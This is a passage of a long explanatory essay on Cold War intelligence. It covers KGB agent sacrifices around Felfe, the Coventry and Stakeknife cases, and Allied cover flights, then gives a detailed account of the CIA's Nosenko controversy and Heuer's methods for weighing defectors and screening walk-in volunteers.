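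The KGB may also have given up one of its spies inside the BND to protect Felfe. In February 1954 a KGB officer, Petr Deryabin, defected with the code names of Felfe and an accomplice, but not their identities. Four months later, the KGB hid an accurate report on the BND's counterespionage base in Karlsruhe and sent a man to tell the police where it was. The police worked out that the Soviets had planted the report, but its accuracy meant there must be a spy at the base. Suspicion eventually fell on Ludwig Albert, a senior officer there. In May 1955 an East German intelligence man who had confessed to the police named Albert as an agent, and a search of Albert's house produced evidence that he was. The CIA's analysts thought the KGB had probably offered him as a scapegoat, but admitted the evidence was circumstantial.

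Michal Goleniewski, a senior Polish intelligence officer secretly working for the CIA, reported that the KGB was willing, "in extreme cases", to sacrifice some of its own agents to improve the standing of another agent inside a Western service. Goleniewski had also informed on his own service for the KGB, and his information led to Felfe's arrest in November 1961. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, recounts Goleniewski's report in a 1987 article on another case. Clark transcribes the article in *The Fallacies of Howard J. Osborn and Richards J. Heuer, et al*. The report does not indicate how often the KGB made such sacrifices.

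Heuer argued that the KGB had sacrificed little in the Felfe operation. The double agents who supported it knew few secrets, and he could find no sign that the KGB had done anything similar for Kim Philby or George Blake, its best-known agents in British intelligence. He suspected that Felfe had thought of the LENA scheme himself. Heuer was answering colleagues who believed that the KGB had sacrificed the secrets of about a dozen sources to deceive the CIA, and he thought Felfe's case was no precedent for a sacrifice that large.

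He exaggerated slightly in saying that the KGB had not needed to give up valid information about itself, since Hofe's reports contained some. But he was right about the scale of the sacrifice and who bore it, since most of the agents the KGB gave away belonged to Soviet military intelligence or to the East Germans.

### Standing by, and the story of Coventry

Felfe's reports also left the KGB with information it couldn't safely use. In 1957 he discovered that the CIA had an excellent source in the office that assigned housing at Karlshorst. The KGB had apparently identified her by 1959, but the East Germans did not arrest her. They watched her travel to West Berlin to meet her case officer while her access to information slowly shrank, and eventually let her escape. The CIA found that the Soviets had left many other agents alone in the same way until August 1961, when the Berlin Wall cut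 the agents off from their case officers. Heuer notes that the KGB seems to have protected Blake similarly. It apparently knew from him about the tunnel that the CIA and MI6 had dug to tap Soviet telephone lines in Berlin, but let them listen for 11 months.

The most famous example, that Winston Churchill sacrificed Coventry to protect Britain's codebreaking, is false. German bombers destroyed the city's centre on the night of 14 November 1940 and killed more than 500 people. In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), F. W. Winterbotham, who had supervised the distribution of decrypted German messages, wrote that he received the city's name that afternoon and passed it to Churchill's office. He said Churchill decided against evacuating Coventry because this would have shown the Germans that Britain was reading their codes. Later writers described this as a deliberate sacrifice.

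Historians who have used the official records, including F. H. Hinsley, the official historian of wartime intelligence, reject the story for several reasons:

- The decrypts revealed a very large raid, code-named Moonlight Sonata, but analysts could not tell from them that the target was Coventry. A captured airman had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but for a slightly later date.
- Churchill's advisers thought London the likelier target. He set out for the country that afternoon, read their latest report in the car and turned back to spend the night in London.
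- The RAF did try to stop the raid. It bombed the German airfields, sent up more than a hundred fighters and tried to jam the radio beams that guided the bombers. The fighters could hardly find aircraft in the dark, and the jammers were set to the wrong tone.

The beams also undermine the supposed motive. Anyone with the right receiver could detect them, so a warning based on them would not have endangered the codebreakers. The British could connect the beams with Coventry only a few hours before the raid, and historians still disagree about exactly when anyone did.

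### Stakeknife

In Northern Ireland, British agencies let people come to harm to protect a source. Stakeknife was an Army agent in the Provisional IRA's Internal Security Unit, which hunted for informers within the IRA, interrogated them and often had them killed. He could therefore warn the Army about people his unit was about to seize, and he took part in some of the crimes himself.

Operation Kenova, an independent police investigation, spent nine years on the agent's case. Its *Final Report*, published in December 2025, puts the number of his surviving intelligence reports at 3,517. The investigators found that "time and again" the authorities had not acted on them, apparently because they put his safety before that of people they could have saved. The files sent to prosecutors implicated him in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people.

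*Operation Kenova Northern Ireland ‘Stakeknife’ Legacy Investigation* (Boutcher, 2024) describes an informal policy of not protecting people whom the IRA suspected of informing, since a rescue might point to the agent who had reported the danger. The security forces sometimes withdrew a surveillance team that was watching an agent, leaving him exposed to torture and murder. Retired police officers told Jon Boutcher, who led the investigation until 2023, that the IRA unit questioned too many people for anyone to keep them all safe. Boutcher accepted that some choices had no right answer, but thought that the authorities should sometimes have saved the person in danger and found a new source.

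The Army also protected Stakeknife from the police. According to a summary of the final report by the Police Service of Northern Ireland, the Army stopped sharing his intelligence with the police for a time in the late 1980s. It suspected that the police had used his intelligence to identify a suspect in a police officer's murder, and feared that this could expose him. His handlers twice flew him out for holidays on military aircraft, knowing that the police wanted him for conspiracy to murder and false imprisonment.

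Defenders of the operation used to say Stakeknife had saved hundreds of lives. Boutcher estimated that Stakeknife's information had saved between "high single figures and low double figures" of identifiable people. That estimate does not subtract the people who died because Stakeknife stayed in place, and Boutcher thought the operation had probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

The larger figure came from the Force Research Unit, the part of the Army that ran him. When it recovered a weapon or bomb, it estimated how many people the device might have killed and credited the source with saving them all, even though the IRA might never have used the device or the Army might have found it another way. Boutcher also pointed out that an agent cannot save hundreds of people without being caught, because the IRA would have begun to suspect an informer after more than a handful of rescues.

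His estimate is uncertain too. He had reviewed about 90% of the written reports attributable to Stakeknife, but they seldom recorded what anyone did with the information, and some warnings may never have been written down. After he published the estimate, MI5 produced more material covering almost all of Stakeknife's career, though it had earlier said that it had handed over everything relevant. The Ministry of Defence had destroyed other papers, including records of the agent's meetings with his handlers. These gaps could raise or lower the estimate, but they are unlikely to raise it from a dozen lives to hundreds.

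Boutcher found that officials did not pass on a long series of warnings. He also investigated a Coventry-like legend about Stakeknife. A book published in 2004 had suggested that the security forces saved Stakeknife from loyalist gunmen by steering them towards another man, but Boutcher found that this did not happen.

### Cover flights

British commanders in the Mediterranean were often able to act on secret information without exposing its source. From 1941, they learned from decrypted messages when supply convoys would leave Italy for the Axis armies in North Africa, and by which routes. Attacking each convoy without warning would soon have made the enemy suspicious, so commanders first sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly within sight of the ships. The crews reported the aircraft, and when bombers, submarines or warships arrived later, the Italians had an obvious explanation for how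 the convoy had been found.

The airmen usually did not know that their discovery had been arranged. Commanders also sent aircraft to search areas they expected to be empty, so that the airmen would not wonder why they were so lucky.

A cover flight resembles a limited hangout aimed at the enemy, since the aircraft really had seen the convoy. When ships were lost for no visible reason, the Germans tended to blame spies in Italian ports or treachery among their allies, which suited the British equally well. Winterbotham claims that after one attack in fog, when no aircraft could have spotted the ships, he sent a congratulatory message to an imaginary agent in Naples, in a cipher the Germans could read. He was wrong about Coventry, which makes this story harder to accept.

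Cover took time and decent weather, and commanders who could not arrange it were supposed to let the target go. They could also spare a few targets to make their success look like luck. In June 1941 the Admiralty knew from decrypts where to find the supply ships that had been waiting in the Atlantic for the battleship *Bismarck*. It decided to leave two alone, but other British warships happened to meet both, and Germany lost them anyway.

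### Was Yurchenko's defection a sacrifice?

Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer, walked into the American embassy in Rome on 1 August 1985 and asked to defect. He gave the CIA leads to two spies. One was Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had dismissed in 1983 while he was preparing for a posting to Moscow. The other was Ronald Pelton, a former employee of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Howard evaded FBI surveillance and reached Moscow, while a court sentenced Pelton to life imprisonment. On 2 November Yurchenko walked out of a Washington restaurant, leaving his CIA escort at the table. Two days later, at the Soviet embassy, he told reporters that the Americans had kidnapped and drugged him, and he then flew home.

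Those who think the KGB sent Yurchenko point out that he gave away very little that it still needed. Of the two agents he exposed, Howard had lost his access two years earlier and Pelton had left his agency in 1979. Howard's exposure also provided a convenient explanation for the CIA's losses in Moscow, many of which were caused by Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer whom Yurchenko did not name. The KGB is not known to have punished Yurchenko, although it normally treated defection as treason.

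The CIA came to believe that Yurchenko was a genuine defector who had changed his mind, and he had plenty of possible reasons. A woman he loved, the wife of a Soviet diplomat in Canada, had turned him away. He had thought he was dying of cancer and learned that he wasn't. Officials had leaked his revelations to the press, and he was unhappy with how the CIA treated him. The KGB had reason to accept his kidnapping story because it was good propaganda and might encourage other defectors to return. Viktor Cherkashin, the counterintelligence chief at the KGB's Washington station, later wrote that the defection had been real.

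Yurchenko was probably a genuine defector. The two exposures are weak evidence of this, because a false defector could have made them almost as easily. His return is better evidence. If the KGB had sent him to keep the Americans blaming Howard, it had good reason to leave him with them, because bringing him home made them doubt everything he had told them. Sending him would also have meant letting the CIA spend three months questioning an officer who knew a great many secrets. His failure to name Ames does not support either side, since he may not have known about Ames.

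### What limits a sacrifice?

A service can get approval to sacrifice agents most easily when they belong to someone else. Heuer, in Clark's transcription, reports the argument that the KGB needed the Politburo's consent to send one of its own staff as a false defector, and would have had to show that no cheaper or safer method would work. By contrast, Hofe was an East German civilian, and the agents he exposed mostly belonged to other services.

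Those services had little reason to put much effort into a scheme that benefited the KGB. After Felfe revealed that one of Soviet military intelligence's agents was really working for the West Germans, the KGB asked the military officers to keep running him as if they suspected nothing. According to the CIA, they did so for four years, but their communications with him became more and more careless. Felfe made use of this by citing it to the BND as proof of Soviet incompetence.

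A service that abandons its agents may also struggle to recruit new ones. Both sides in the dispute over naming Stakeknife use this argument. Newspapers identified him in 2003 as Freddie Scappaticci, who denied it on oath, and the government has never confirmed the name. In response to the final report, the UK Government said that identifying agents could endanger national security and that it would decide after a pending Supreme Court judgment. Boutcher argues that potential agents will be reassured only if the state admits where it failed to protect their predecessors. The Northern Ireland Affairs Committee's *Operation Kenova* (2026) also calls for him to be named.

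The law did little to restrain Stakeknife's handlers at the time. Some agents in Northern Ireland told their handlers about crimes before committing them and received assurances that they would never stand trial. Boutcher concludes that the security forces had no power to give such assurances or authorise the crimes. He cites a 2012 review by Desmond de Silva, which blamed successive governments for a "wilful and abject failure" to provide a legal framework. British law now regulates agents closely, and since 2021 has allowed certain agencies to authorise some criminal conduct in advance. A handler who lets an agent take part in a crime today must therefore justify it to someone outside his unit.

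The people a service sacrifices may also talk. Begoum warns that an agent under clumsy pressure may tell the other side the truth simply to escape. The man who led the police to the KGB's planted report on the Karlsruhe base later confessed that he had been acting a part. A sacrificed agent who does not know why he was caught cannot explain the plan, but he may know other things. Albert had spent months telling American Army counterintelligence, correctly, that Felfe was an enemy agent. In July 1955, on a night when his interrogators thought he was ready to talk, his jailers found him hanged. His accusations led to a review in which the BND asked Felfe, "officer to officer", whether he had belonged to the Nazi security service. Felfe said no and kept his job for another five years, although wartime records in Berlin would have disproved his answer.

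## How should conflicting signs about a source be weighed? The case of Yuri Nosenko

The CIA imprisoned the KGB defector Yuri Nosenko as a Soviet plant, then cleared him and hired him as a consultant. Its officers reached these opposite conclusions from much the same evidence because they disagreed about which kinds of evidence mattered. Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst who doubted that the KGB had sacrificed much for Felfe, sorted their arguments into five approaches in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), the article that Clark transcribed. It appeared in *Studies in Intelligence* as a secret document, and H. Bradford Westerfield reprinted it in *Inside CIA's Private World* (1995). Heuer had reviewed all six of the agency's major studies of the case and had changed his own mind about it.

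### From Geneva to a CIA cell

Nosenko was a middle-ranking KGB officer and the son of a former minister of shipbuilding. In June 1962 he was in Geneva as security officer to a Soviet disarmament delegation. According to *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), he offered the CIA information for about $250, to replace money he said someone had stolen. He exposed a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty and agreed to meet again, but never in Moscow.

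In January 1964 Nosenko came back to Geneva and said he wanted to defect at once. He also said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before killing President Kennedy two months earlier. Nosenko assured the Americans that the KGB had never had anything to do with Oswald.

James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, already thought the KGB had sent Nosenko. So did Tennent Bagley, who had met Nosenko in Geneva and later became deputy chief of the CIA's Soviet division. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected in Helsinki in December 1961, had predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him, and Nosenko seemed to fit that prediction.

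In April 1964 the CIA locked Nosenko up and began a hostile interrogation. It held him for more than three years, much of it in near-total isolation. He admitted to several lies but never that the KGB had sent him. In August 1966 Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director, gave the Soviet division 60 days to finish its case, and Bagley delivered his report six months later. The Office of Security took over in October 1967. One of its officers, Bruce Solie, questioned Nosenko amicably for nine months and concluded that he was a genuine defector.

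| Date | Study | Main subject | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1967 | Bagley's "Thousand Pager" (835 pages) | Gaps and contradictions in Nosenko's story | Controlled by the KGB |
| February 1968 | The "Green Book", Bagley's report cut to 407 pages | The same | Controlled by the KGB |
| October 1968 | Solie's report | The value of Nosenko's information | Genuine |
| January 1969 | The "Wise Men" report, by three Soviet division officers | The 14 most important anomalies | Genuine, by two votes to one |
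| 1976 | John Hart's "The Monster Plot" | How the CIA had handled the case | Genuine |
| 1981 | Jack Fieldhouse's report | Bagley's arguments and their historical background | Genuine |

Helms gave Bagley a medal for unmasking Nosenko and, about four years later, gave Solie one for rehabilitating him.

### Motive

An analyst who starts from motive asks whether the opponent had a reason, an opportunity and the means to deceive, then tries to reconstruct the plan. In the early 1960s the KGB seemed to have an obvious reason, which was to protect a mole in the CIA. The West had just discovered that Philby, Blake and Felfe were Soviet spies, and both Golitsyn and Goleniewski reported that the KGB had someone in the CIA too. Two of the CIA's best sources in Soviet military intelligence, Pyotr Popov and Oleg Penkovsky, had been caught, and a mole might have betrayed them.

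If there was a mole, the KGB would want to protect him, and Nosenko's information could have helped do that. He said that the KGB had caught Popov by tracking letters that an American diplomat mailed in Moscow, after a maid had dusted the diplomat's clothes with a chemical. If so, nobody in the CIA had betrayed Popov. Nosenko also described about ten operations that Golitsyn had already reported, although the two men had worked in different parts of the KGB. He might have come to steer investigators away from Golitsyn's leads.

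From this Angleton and his colleagues developed the "master plot", which its critics renamed the "monster plot". They believed that the KGB had a mole high in the CIA and was protecting him with false defectors and double agents, eventually about a dozen of them. Angleton had learned about the Double-Cross system as a young officer in wartime London. By Royden's account, he told his staff in 1966 that the KGB's moles in the CIA showed Moscow whether its deceptions were believed, as decrypted messages had done for the British. The argument was circular, because it used the mole to explain why the KGB would send Nosenko and used Nosenko as evidence that there was a mole.

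Heuer objected to relying on motive because most people have the motive, opportunity and means to cheat on their taxes but don't. An analyst must also show that the opponent habitually uses this kind of deception. Angleton's favourite precedent was the Trust, a sham monarchist underground that the Soviet secret police used to fool Western services in the 1920s. At a 2012 conference, the historian Christopher Andrew called this comparison misleading (proceedings in Hoffman and Ostermann, *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*, 2014). He noted that MI5 and MI6 had fewer than a hundred officers between them at the time of the Trust. He also thought the KGB of the early 1960s was too clumsy for a flawless deception on this scale. Golitsyn himself had reported that the KGB sacked or demoted at least 17 officers after one of its assassins defected.

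The overlap between Nosenko's information and Golitsyn's turned out to count in Nosenko's favour. In three of the most important cases that both men reported, Nosenko gave better details, which let Western services shut down the KGB's operations, so he had not diverted investigators.

### Anomalies and inconsistencies

Counterintelligence officers more often look for inconsistencies within a source's story, and between the story and other evidence or what they think is normal in his service. Bagley wrote 835 pages on Nosenko this way. Nosenko gave three different dates for joining the KGB and lied about his rank. He claimed to have been deputy chief, in 1960 and 1961, of the section that worked against the American embassy, but he did not know about operations that the CIA thought a deputy chief must have known. He also said that the KGB had tried to turn Oswald away without interviewing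 him, although Oswald had been a radar operator in the US Marines.

Later investigators traced many of these problems to causes that had nothing to do with KGB control:

- *Translation.* One of the two CIA officers at the 1962 meetings took notes despite his mediocre Russian. The other later dictated an English "transcript" from poor recordings and followed those notes. A repairman of code machines became a "mechanic", and when Nosenko corrected this in 1964, his interrogators accused him of changing his story.
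- *False assumptions.* Nosenko had called himself a *zamestitel*, which is closer to "assistant" than to an American deputy who knows everything his chief knows.
- *Shame and vanity.* He changed the date when he joined the KGB to hide that he had failed an examination in Marxism-Leninism and graduated a year late. His parents' influence had got him the job and more than once saved it.
- *Memory.* He probably confused two hiding places for messages in Moscow, one of which Penkovsky had used.

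The three "Wise Men" of 1969 easily agreed that most of the inconsistencies Bagley had raised were insignificant. All three had to address any anomaly that even one of them considered important, which left 14. They did not find it hard to construct innocent explanations for these. One officer who had thought Nosenko was a plant changed his mind, and the remaining dissenter became much less sure.

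Heuer admits that many of these innocent explanations were only plausible alternatives. Nosenko's story about Oswald still has no good explanation. Even Hart, who defended him before Congress in 1978, called that part of Nosenko's testimony "incredible" and suggested ignoring it.

Several of the anomalies were more likely to come from a genuine defector than from a dangle. The KGB would surely have made a false defector memorise the date he joined and briefed him on embassy operations that the CIA already knew about. A bad transcript or an inflated job title could each produce dozens of contradictions, so the number of anomalies was weaker evidence than people thought.

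### The litmus test

A service can also compare a new source with one whose reliability it has already judged. This works well if that judgment is right. The CIA's officers were certain that Nosenko was a false defector, so they suspected anyone who supported his story.

In the autumn of 1963, Aleksandr Cherepanov, a former KGB officer working in the Soviet book trade, gave a visiting American couple 103 pages of KGB papers and asked them to take the papers to the US embassy. A senior diplomat there decided that the papers were a provocation and had them returned to the Soviet authorities, though the CIA copied them first. The KGB quickly worked out who had written the accompanying note. Nosenko later said that he had joined the search for Cherepanov and that the KGB had executed him.

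Heuer does not blame the CIA for this death. The diplomat acted out of an ordinary fear of provocation, not belief in the master plot. But that theory then led Angleton's side to dismiss the papers for which Cherepanov had risked his life. One of the papers confirmed Nosenko's account of how the KGB had caught Popov, and Nosenko said that the papers were authentic. Angleton's side concluded that the two men were vouching for each other on the KGB's orders. Royden reports that an exhaustive CIA review later found Cherepanov genuine "without question".

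The theory endangered Yuri Loginov, a KGB "illegal" (a spy who lives abroad under a false identity without the protection of an embassy) who had volunteered to the CIA in 1961. In 1964 he brought the CIA a top-secret KGB manual on recruiting Americans, which it judged authentic and used to improve security. He also reported that he had seen the KGB search Cherepanov's country house, which was next door to his own father's, and that the KGB had cancelled his mission to Canada because of Nosenko's defection. Those two reports led the CIA to conclude that he was a KGB plant and that the KGB had given up the manual to make him believable.

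When Loginov next came to the West, the CIA arranged for South Africa to arrest him. He spent six months in solitary confinement, and then two CIA officers interrogated him for more than three months. He would not say that the KGB had sent him. East Germany then offered to include him in a prisoner exchange, and the CIA encouraged this although he begged it not to. At the exchange point in July 1969, he resisted for four hours before his guards forced him across. Later reports suggested that the KGB had shot him, but nobody has confirmed this. His resistance was evidence in his favour, since a loyal KGB man would have had little reason to fear going home.

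Bagley told the 2012 conference that Loginov's case had been "badly misreported" and that the CIA rejected no defectors or volunteers from the Soviet bloc in Angleton's time. He did not explain at the conference what the reports got wrong.

### Cost accounting

Another way to judge a source is by how much his information harms the opponent. If the harm is greater than anything the opponent could hope to gain by deception, the analyst concludes that there is none. Heuer observes that this approach comes naturally to reports officers, whose job is to judge and distribute what sources produce. One example is Leonard McCoy, the reports officer who defended Nosenko from 1965 onwards. He wrote a 31-page paper on the value of Nosenko's information, and when the head of the Soviet division dismissed it, McCoy bypassed him and appealed to Helms.

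Nosenko gave the CIA information on some 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners who had interested the KGB. He also described about 2,000 KGB staff officers and 300 of its Soviet agents or contacts. The FBI credited Solie's friendly interviews with at least nine new counterintelligence cases. But long lists can be padded. "Interest" covered everything from a file to a successful recruitment, and a former KGB officer could name many colleagues without exposing a single operation.

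The microphones in the American embassy in Moscow are stronger evidence. Nosenko identified which offices were bugged and where the microphones were in each, and his details persuaded the State Department to tear out the walls. Workers found 52 microphones, 47 of which still worked. Bagley argued that Nosenko had given nothing away, because Golitsyn had already said that the KGB was bugging the embassy, but Golitsyn's warning was too general to lead anyone to the devices.

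A calculation like this can count against deception, but finding that the disclosures did little damage cannot show that the source is deceptive. As in the earlier worked example, most genuine sources have nothing so damaging to disclose.

Even a large sacrifice cannot completely rule out deception, since some goal might always be important enough to justify it. Judging a source by what the opponent gave up is therefore least reliable in the rare operation with very high stakes, when the opponent will sacrifice the most. The two sides in the Nosenko case also made very different guesses about how much the KGB would sacrifice, and his critics judged his disclosures unfairly. They said that the KGB lost nothing when Nosenko described an operation another defector had already reported, but when nobody else had reported it, they said that they could not confirm it.

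They also disparaged what Nosenko knew about the Soviet government, as distinct from its spies. A March 1964 memo to the head of the clandestine service called this reporting "practically nil". According to an internal rebuttal that the CIA released with its Kennedy assassination records, three people in the clandestine service had the experience to judge it, and no one had asked any of them.

### Prediction

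Heuer's last approach is to treat deception as a hypothesis and write down what should happen if it is true, before finding out whether it does. An analyst who has done this will find it harder to explain away a disappointing result. The approach works only while a case is still producing new information, and it requires people to specify how they could be wrong. Nobody used it explicitly in the Nosenko case.

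The master plot did raise expectations, however, which can serve as tests in hindsight:

1. *Nosenko might confess.* His interrogators had complete control over him and thought they already knew the KGB's plan. He did not confess, and neither did Loginov. This is fairly weak evidence, since a well-trained agent might hold out.
2. *The CIA would find the mole.* Only a limited number of officers could have been in the right position, but a long search found no such person.
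3. *Nosenko's leads would be worthless.* The agents he identified should have lost their access already, or the trail should have gone cold. This was true of some leads, but a significant number exposed valuable KGB agents.

The third test was the best, because its result could have supported either conclusion and did not depend on how well anyone held up under interrogation. Golitsyn's famous prediction that the KGB would send someone after him was much less useful, because almost any later defector could have fitted it. The part that could be tested was that this person would speak against Golitsyn, and Nosenko never did.

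### How the theory became impossible to disprove

Hart's study, which the CIA has released in stages since 2017, shows how the believers dealt with evidence that should have counted against their view. In 1964 Nosenko urged the agency to recruit two old friends, Vladimir Suslov at the United Nations in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev at UNESCO in Paris. The CIA had independent reports that both men might be open to an approach. These reports would normally have strengthened Nosenko's suggestion, but the Soviet division took the ones about Suslov as support for its suspicion that the KGB was offering him as bait.

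Hart wrote that the theory had "shattered the whole basis for confirmation". If the KGB might be directing every source, agreement between two of them could be part of the plan. MI5 had controlled Germany's agents in this way, but the Germans could have discovered it by finding one agent whom MI5 did not control. Angleton's side had no equivalent test, because they treated any new source who contradicted the theory as part of the deception.

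This also breaks a rule of probability. Suppose officers think there is a 60% chance that a source is a dangle, and they are about to investigate one of his leads. If a successful lead would raise the figure to 70%, a failed one must lower it below 60%, because the two possible new figures, weighted by how likely each is, must average 60%. Officers who would raise the figure after either result are not learning from the investigation.

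Valuable disclosures also made the supposed plot seem larger. The believers reasoned that if the KGB was willing to give away this much, the mole must be very important. Suspicion moved up the CIA, and various people came to consider the heads of the Soviet division and the counterintelligence staff, and even the agency's director, as possible moles. Some officers eventually decided that there had to be a limit to what the KGB would give away. One told Heuer that his doubts began when he learned that an East European officer had been giving the CIA important military documents for years. He thought the KGB might sacrifice a few spies to protect a mole, but he could not believe it would sacrifice the Warsaw Pact's military secrets.

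Golitsyn's claims had grown in a similar way. Royden writes that Golitsyn first ruled out any KGB agent in the CIA "as high as a country desk". By October 1964 he was saying there might be 30 moles. He had inferred the extra ones mostly from reading CIA files and from his ideas of how the KGB worked. The search he inspired confirmed one of them, a former contract agent called Igor Orlov who had stopped working for the CIA in 1961. Congress later compensated one officer whom the CIA had pressed to resign and the family of another whose career had stalled.

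Nobody could check the theory as a whole because Angleton never wrote it down. Hart found no complete, documented report on the threat in the files of Angleton's staff. According to the London Review of Books' *The Monster Plot*, Angleton preferred to explain it without notes, in briefings that took up much of several days.

The KGB made much the same mistake. Andrew told the 2012 conference that for almost two years during the Second World War, Moscow believed Philby and most of his fellow Cambridge spies were part of a British deception. It sent eight men to London to follow them and catch them meeting their nonexistent British controllers.

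### Bagley's reply

Bagley never accepted that Nosenko was genuine. He wrote to a new CIA director about it in 1981 and made his case publicly in *Spy Wars* (2007). Goulden (2007), reviewing the book for the *Washington Times*, thought he argued it strongly. Volodarsky and the former KGB officer Gordievsky, who had spied for Britain, called Bagley the greatest expert on the case, chiefly because he had been at the first meetings with Nosenko. Being there gave him knowledge his critics lacked, but it also made him a party to the dispute, and the record of those meetings was badly flawed.

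Mistranslation and vanity cannot explain at least one anomaly in Nosenko's case. He arrived in Geneva in 1964 with a KGB travel order from the hunt for Cherepanov. It described him as a lieutenant colonel, but he later admitted that he had been only a captain. KGB rules required him to hand in the order before his next payday, so Bagley wanted to know how he had kept it and why he had brought it. Thomas Graves quotes these questions in the online thread where Clark posted Heuer's article, and Heuer does not answer them. The KGB could have made the document to support a false rank, but that would have been strange if its agent was then going to confess his true rank.

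Bagley also denied that suspicion had paralysed the CIA's work against the Soviet Union, but Royden cites veterans who said it had. Hart agreed the damage was serious but lacked the time to document it fully, so its extent remains uncertain.

Bagley was partly right about moles. He told the 2012 conference that the KGB had at least two inside the CIA in Angleton's time, and that circumstantial evidence pointed to two more. Heuer also acknowledged several, but said they were contract agents and that no KGB source seemed to have been in a position to betray the CIA's spies in Soviet intelligence. The existence of some moles does not prove that there was the particular one the master plot theory depended on, or that Nosenko was protecting him.

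Writers still disagree about Nosenko. Graves reports that John Newman and Peter Dale Scott, who both write about the Kennedy assassination, have come to accept Bagley's view. Andrew, who has worked extensively on KGB records, disagrees with it. He told the conference that while the CIA was trying to make Nosenko confess, the KGB had him near the top of a list of traitors to assassinate. The KGB could easily have staged public complaints about a false defector, but an internal list is harder to explain as part of a deception. Heuer adds that later Soviet sources described real distress in the KGB at Nosenko's defection. If they were all lying too, the KGB had concealed its true work from most of its own officers for 25 years.

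Nosenko was therefore probably a genuine defector who lied about himself. The travel order and the Oswald story leave some doubt, but the working microphones, the agents he exposed and the evidence from later defectors outweigh them.

### Was the suspicion reasonable?

Heuer had believed in the master plot himself. He was the headquarters officer on Goleniewski's case when the reports about Felfe and a mole in the CIA came in, and he had seen how much damage one well-placed spy could do. Even after he had rejected the theory, he thought it would have been "irresponsible not to have seriously considered this possibility". But he objected that Bagley's side then set out to prove the theory and, over the years, did not notice how much evidence was building up against it.

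He suggested that once serious doubts arose, the Soviet division should have told one of its officers to assume that Nosenko was innocent and test how well the evidence fitted. The division never did this, and Helms gave the case to another office. There, Solie looked for valuable information and tended to accept any reasonable excuse for an anomaly. This approach gave the right answer about Nosenko but might have given the wrong one about a dangled agent who had been supplied with good information. Westerfield, in his introduction to the reprinted article, says that Nosenko's exoneration eventually contributed to "years of reluctance to suspect even Aldrich Ames". Bagley similarly complained that after Angleton, people dismissed suspicion itself as "sick-think".

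The case led Heuer to a method he called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations, judges each piece of evidence against all of them, and sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well. *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* (Vaart and Bruce, 2018) describes an early success, in which an analyst who had just taken Heuer's course on deception applied the method to a fire that had apparently destroyed Libya's chemical weapons plant at Rabta. American intelligence had accepted the fire as an accident, but the analyst showed that Libya had staged the loss.

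## How did services screen volunteers, and what did their mistakes cost?

The CIA had years to decide whether Nosenko was genuine. An officer who meets a new walk-in may have only an hour, because the volunteer's colleagues could notice his absence. The officer can err by refusing a genuine volunteer or by accepting one the other side controls.

### The first hours

Begoum describes the initial screening as a kind of interrogation, though it may look like a relaxed conversation. He had in mind people who say they already work for a hostile service, but most of the steps suit any walk-in:

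1. The officer establishes who the man is and examines his documents.
2. He asks for as much detail as possible about the man's organisation and his job there, which shows what secrets he could know.
3. He compares the motives the man professes with those he can infer. Someone may claim to love democracy and show no other sign of it. Begoum thought that vindictive people often made the best double agents.
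4. He gets a first sample of information, including leads that his service can investigate.
5. The service searches its files for the man's name and for his relatives, friends and business contacts.
6. It gives him a polygraph test early on and repeats it later, although the accuracy of the machine is disputed.

One or two sessions usually provide enough material for the checks. Begoum wanted the checks done very quickly, because "it is not possible to un-recruit a man".

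The service then has four questions to answer. First, has the man told it everything? This is mainly a search for hidden ties to another service. Second, does he have "stayability", meaning both lasting access to the target and the nerve for a double life? Third, does the adversary trust him? Signs of trust include the seniority of his case officer there and the training and equipment he has received. Fourth, can the service control his communications with both sides? Begoum would not reject a man for failing on one or even two of these points, but he would expect unusually large benefits in return.

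During the Cold War, the CIA could seldom question a volunteer in Moscow at length or give him a polygraph test. Paul Redmond, a former head of CIA counterintelligence, wrote that services in such places had to rely on the value of the information, any corroboration of it, and the circumstances of the case, particularly how it started. Alexander Orleans quotes him in a 2025 article about a KGB dangle, published in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*.

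### Gerber's review and the staff-officer rule

The CIA had good reason to fear dangles because the KGB regularly sent false volunteers to Americans in Moscow to identify CIA officers for expulsion and learn how they worked. Soviet officers feared dangles too. A top-secret 1971 KGB manual, excerpted in The Interpreter's *Notes on Exposure of the Enemy's Set-Ups*, warned that Western services used them to expose Soviet intelligence officers and paralyse their work.

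But under Angleton's influence, the CIA came to treat almost every Soviet volunteer as a provocation. Burton Gerber, an operations officer who had worked against Soviet targets in Eastern Europe, doubted that this was wise. The Washington Times (2015), quoting a book by David Hoffman, reports that Gerber pulled the files on everyone who had volunteered information in Moscow over about fifteen years. He concluded that the agency had routinely turned away genuine volunteers, and Richard Helms endorsed his findings. Orleans dates the study to July 1971 and agrees with Gerber that most of the supposed provocations were probably genuine. The American embassy's return of Cherepanov's papers shows how such a mistake could harm the volunteer.

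Gerber also found that the KGB had not used one of its own staff officers as a dangle in any of the cases he studied. This was probably because a staff officer knew too much and might really defect. Over the years, his colleagues in the Soviet division came to assume, as a rule of thumb, that the KGB never dangled staff officers. FBI agents separately came to believe much the same. No public evidence suggests that Gerber meant his finding as a guarantee.

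The finding could not support such a rule. Suppose a service has examined 30 known dangles, and none was a staff officer. If one dangle in ten were a staff officer, there would still be about a 4% chance of finding none in a sample of 30, so the true share could be nearly one in ten. Successful dangles would also be missing from the sample, because the files would list them as genuine sources. The KGB later exploited the rule, which was tempting because it is much easier to verify that a man works for the KGB than to verify his loyalties.

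### Penkovsky, Tolkachev and Mitrokhin

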